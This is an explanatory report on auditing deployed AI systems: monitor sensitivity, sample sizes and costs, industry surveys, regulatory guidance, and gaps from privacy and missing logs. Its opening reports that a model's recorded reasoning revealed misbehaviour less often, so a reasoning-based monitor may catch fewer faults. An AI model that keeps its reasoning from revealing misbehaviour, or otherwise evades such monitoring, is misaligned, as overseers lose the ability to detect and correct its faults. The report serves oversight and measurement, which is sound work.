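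In September 2026 OpenAI extended monitoring to customers' use of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the monitoring covers all work in which the model uses tools, and that this takes significant computing power. It also reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

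The number of flags could halve without the number of faults halving. OpenAI also found that Astra's recorded reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour, so a monitor that relies on it may catch a smaller share. If a monitor's sensitivity fell from 90% to 45%, it would catch half as many faults even if the model's behaviour hadn't changed. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra is better behaved, but measuring how much of the drop in flags comes from better behaviour would require auditing random unflagged runs from both models.

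Other developers' monitoring is hard to compare with OpenAI's because much of the information is confidential. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies told METR how they monitored their internal use of AI, then approved which non-public details it could publish. Rein and Kaufman's public account is a small part of a 61-page private report, and OpenAI could redact whatever it considered confidential. Pinterest is an exception among large operators, having published its sampling formula and its daily number of labels.

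### The advice to score 1% to 10% of traffic

Practical guides often recommend scoring between 1% and 10% of live traffic. But precision depends on the number of audits, and the same percentage can produce very different numbers depending on traffic volume.

The table shows how long a 5% sample takes to reach 299 outputs, the number needed for a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 1 output in 100. It also shows the monthly cost at $4 per human audit and 2 cents per verdict by an automated judge.

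| Requests a day | Outputs checked a day | Time to reach 299 | Monthly cost with people | Monthly cost with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 6 days | $6,000 | $30 |
| 33,000 (the invented company) | 1,670 | 4 hours | $200,000 | $1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 9 minutes | $6 million | $30,000 |

A 5% rate for human audits may be too low for a small operator and is very expensive for a large one. The rate is affordable with an automated judge, which may be what "scoring" means in the guides. But scoring more outputs doesn't correct the judge's mistakes, and if the company wants the judge to find faults in time to correct them, a 5% sample leaves 95% of the faults unread.

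Auditing a flat percentage also directs most human audits to where faults do the least harm. If the company audited 5% of everything, 40,000 of its 50,000 audits would go to general questions and only 250 to irreversible account actions.

### Surveys on releasing changes without human review

Surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat give some evidence of how far companies trust automated checks. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the headline figure fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The figure covers organisations that use autonomous agents and either let some of the agents' changes to live systems go ahead on automated test results alone, or are building systems to allow this within a year.

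The figure therefore combines current practice with plans. In August, 32% of these organisations already allowed such changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% were working towards allowing them. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. For a random sample of 118, the margin of error on 56% would be about 9 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a 19-point fall. But neither sample was random. Both were made up of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and the two surveys had different respondents. More of the August respondents had the final say on buying AI, 53% compared with 44%. Plumb points out that the figure also fell among respondents with the final say, from 88% to 61%, so this difference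 alone doesn't account for the decline.

Other differences between the groups might explain part of the apparent loss of trust. The share of respondents using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. More than a quarter of large companies are unlikely to have adopted one supplier's tools in a few weeks, so the August survey more likely reached a different set of companies.

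The question also concerned approval before a change takes effect, so the answers can't be used to work out how many outputs anyone audits afterwards. A company could require a person's approval for every change and never audit an answer to a customer. The survey does give a reason to audit, because 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI before release reported at least one case in the past year in which an agent or AI feature passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. When asked which kind of spending on reliability would grow most, 30% chose human review and 26% chose tools for observing live systems, a difference too small to mean much.

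### No official audit rate

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), the main US government survey of the subject, gives no official audit rate. The survey, written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards, collects problems from three workshops and 87 papers. It lists as open questions how often to monitor and whether to do so on a schedule or in response to particular events. One participant asked whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous.

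The same list includes how to balance automated and human checks, whether monitoring should depend on the level of risk, and how monitoring differs from an audit. Participants wanted "deviation thresholds", set against a baseline, that would trigger a review or a correction. They also complained that reliable labels for checking live outputs were scarce. One of the papers describes such labels as often late, costly or unavailable, which is a reason to study methods that need fewer of them.

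NIST held the workshops in April and May 2025 and stopped collecting papers that June, so the March 2026 report records what specialists found unsettled about a year earlier. It doesn't test any method. Some of the questions have workable answers from older fields, such as the control charts and switching rules that factories use, and Rao and colleagues mention that people may be overlooking relevant research outside AI.

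Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, in proportion to the risks. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. An assistant that handles refunds would usually fall outside this category.

The original Act set August 2026 as the start of the duty for most high-risk systems and required the European Commission to adopt a template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the start to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and replacing the binding template with guidance. Neither the original article nor the proposed change sets an audit rate.

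US guidance for two heavily regulated industries, medical devices and banking, doesn't set an audit rate either. The Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices that use AI discusses plans for monitoring their performance after sale, but doesn't specify what share of outputs people should check. The 2026 US guidance to banks on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't set how many chatbot answers a bank should read.

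A fixed percentage in law would have the same defects as the rule of thumb. A regulator that wanted a minimum amount of evidence could instead set the maximum fault rate and the confidence it requires. If an operator had to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of outputs in each high-risk request type were faulty, it would need at least 299 random audits of each type, however much traffic it had, and more if reviewers found any faults.

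### Outputs that reviewers may not read

An operator can audit only the outputs it has a right to read, however many it chooses to check. Participants in NIST's workshops said it was difficult to keep a system open to inspection without invading its users' privacy. Removing names may not be enough, because the time and details of an agent's activities can help identify the person it worked for.

Records of activity may also contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and its contracts with business customers may prevent sharing too, according to one of the papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed. A model's supplier may therefore be unable to see the conversations in which its model fails, while the firm that uses the model can see them but can't pass them on. The firm then has to do the audits itself and send the supplier only the counts and a description of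 each kind of fault.

Suppose a fifth of the invented company's requests come from business customers whose contracts forbid its staff to read them. The company draws its 4,000 audits from the rest and measures a fault rate of 0.93%. If the unread fifth has a fault rate of 4%, the true overall rate is about 1.5%. The company can't detect this by auditing more of the readable traffic or by using sampling weights. It should report 0.93% as the rate for the four fifths of requests that reviewers could read.

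The company could ask the excluded customers for permission, but those who agree may use the assistant differently from those who refuse. It could also ask a customer's own staff to audit a random sample by the same written standard and report only the totals. This keeps the conversations private and gives every output a chance of being audited, though the customer's staff may be stricter or more lenient than the company's reviewers. Planting the same known faults in both groups' queues would help measure the difference.

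Privacy tools can remove the evidence that a reviewer needs. Some monitoring tools provide only combined figures about how people use a system, which can show that refund disputes have doubled but not whether a particular refund was right. Blacking out names, account numbers and other personal details can also hide errors. If an assistant gives one customer another customer's address, and a program blacks out every address before the audit, the reviewer sees nothing wrong. A program that checks the details against the customer's record before removing them could flag the mismatch without showing anyone the address.

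Promises to delete data affect the timing of audits. If the company must delete conversations after seven days, a sample drawn at the end of the month contains only the last week and would miss a bad release on the 10th. The company therefore has to sample about 133 outputs every day and finish auditing them within seven days. A backlog would reduce the number of audits and would probably make the measured fault rate too low, because reviewers who are short of time tend to leave the longest and most complicated cases until last, and those would be deleted unread.

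### Missing logs

An output can also be missing from the sample because nobody recorded it. Participants in the workshops reported difficulty keeping logs when a system runs across many machines and services. Communication delays make it impossible to record what all the agents in a group are doing at the same instant. Employees may also use AI services through personal accounts, which leaves their employer with no record.

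Logs missing by chance would do little harm, but a breakdown that causes a fault can also destroy the record of it. Suppose the company loses the logs of 1% of its outputs, or 10,000 a month, mostly from crashed sessions, and 2,000 of those outputs were faulty. The remaining 990,000 outputs contain 7,300 faults, so a random sample of them would show a fault rate of about 0.74% instead of 0.93%. The missing logs hide more than a fifth of the faults. The usual margin of error doesn't account for this, because it covers only random variation in sampling the outputs that have logs.

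The company can calculate how much error missing logs could cause if it counts requests as they arrive, separately from the logs. When 1% of the logs are missing, the true fault rate is between 0.73%, if every missing output was sound, and 1.73%, if every one was faulty. That range is wider than the margin of error from 4,000 audits, so repairing the logs would improve the estimate more than hiring reviewers. The company should count each request type separately, because 500 missing logs would be a tiny share of general questions but a tenth of all account actions.

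It can narrow the range by investigating a random sample of the missing outputs through other records. For an account action such as a closure, it can check whether the assistant closed the account and call the customer to find out whether they wanted that. For a general question, there may be nothing left to check.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Their providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. The logs need not contain the full text of an answer, so an operator can comply and still have too little information for a reviewer to judge the answer.
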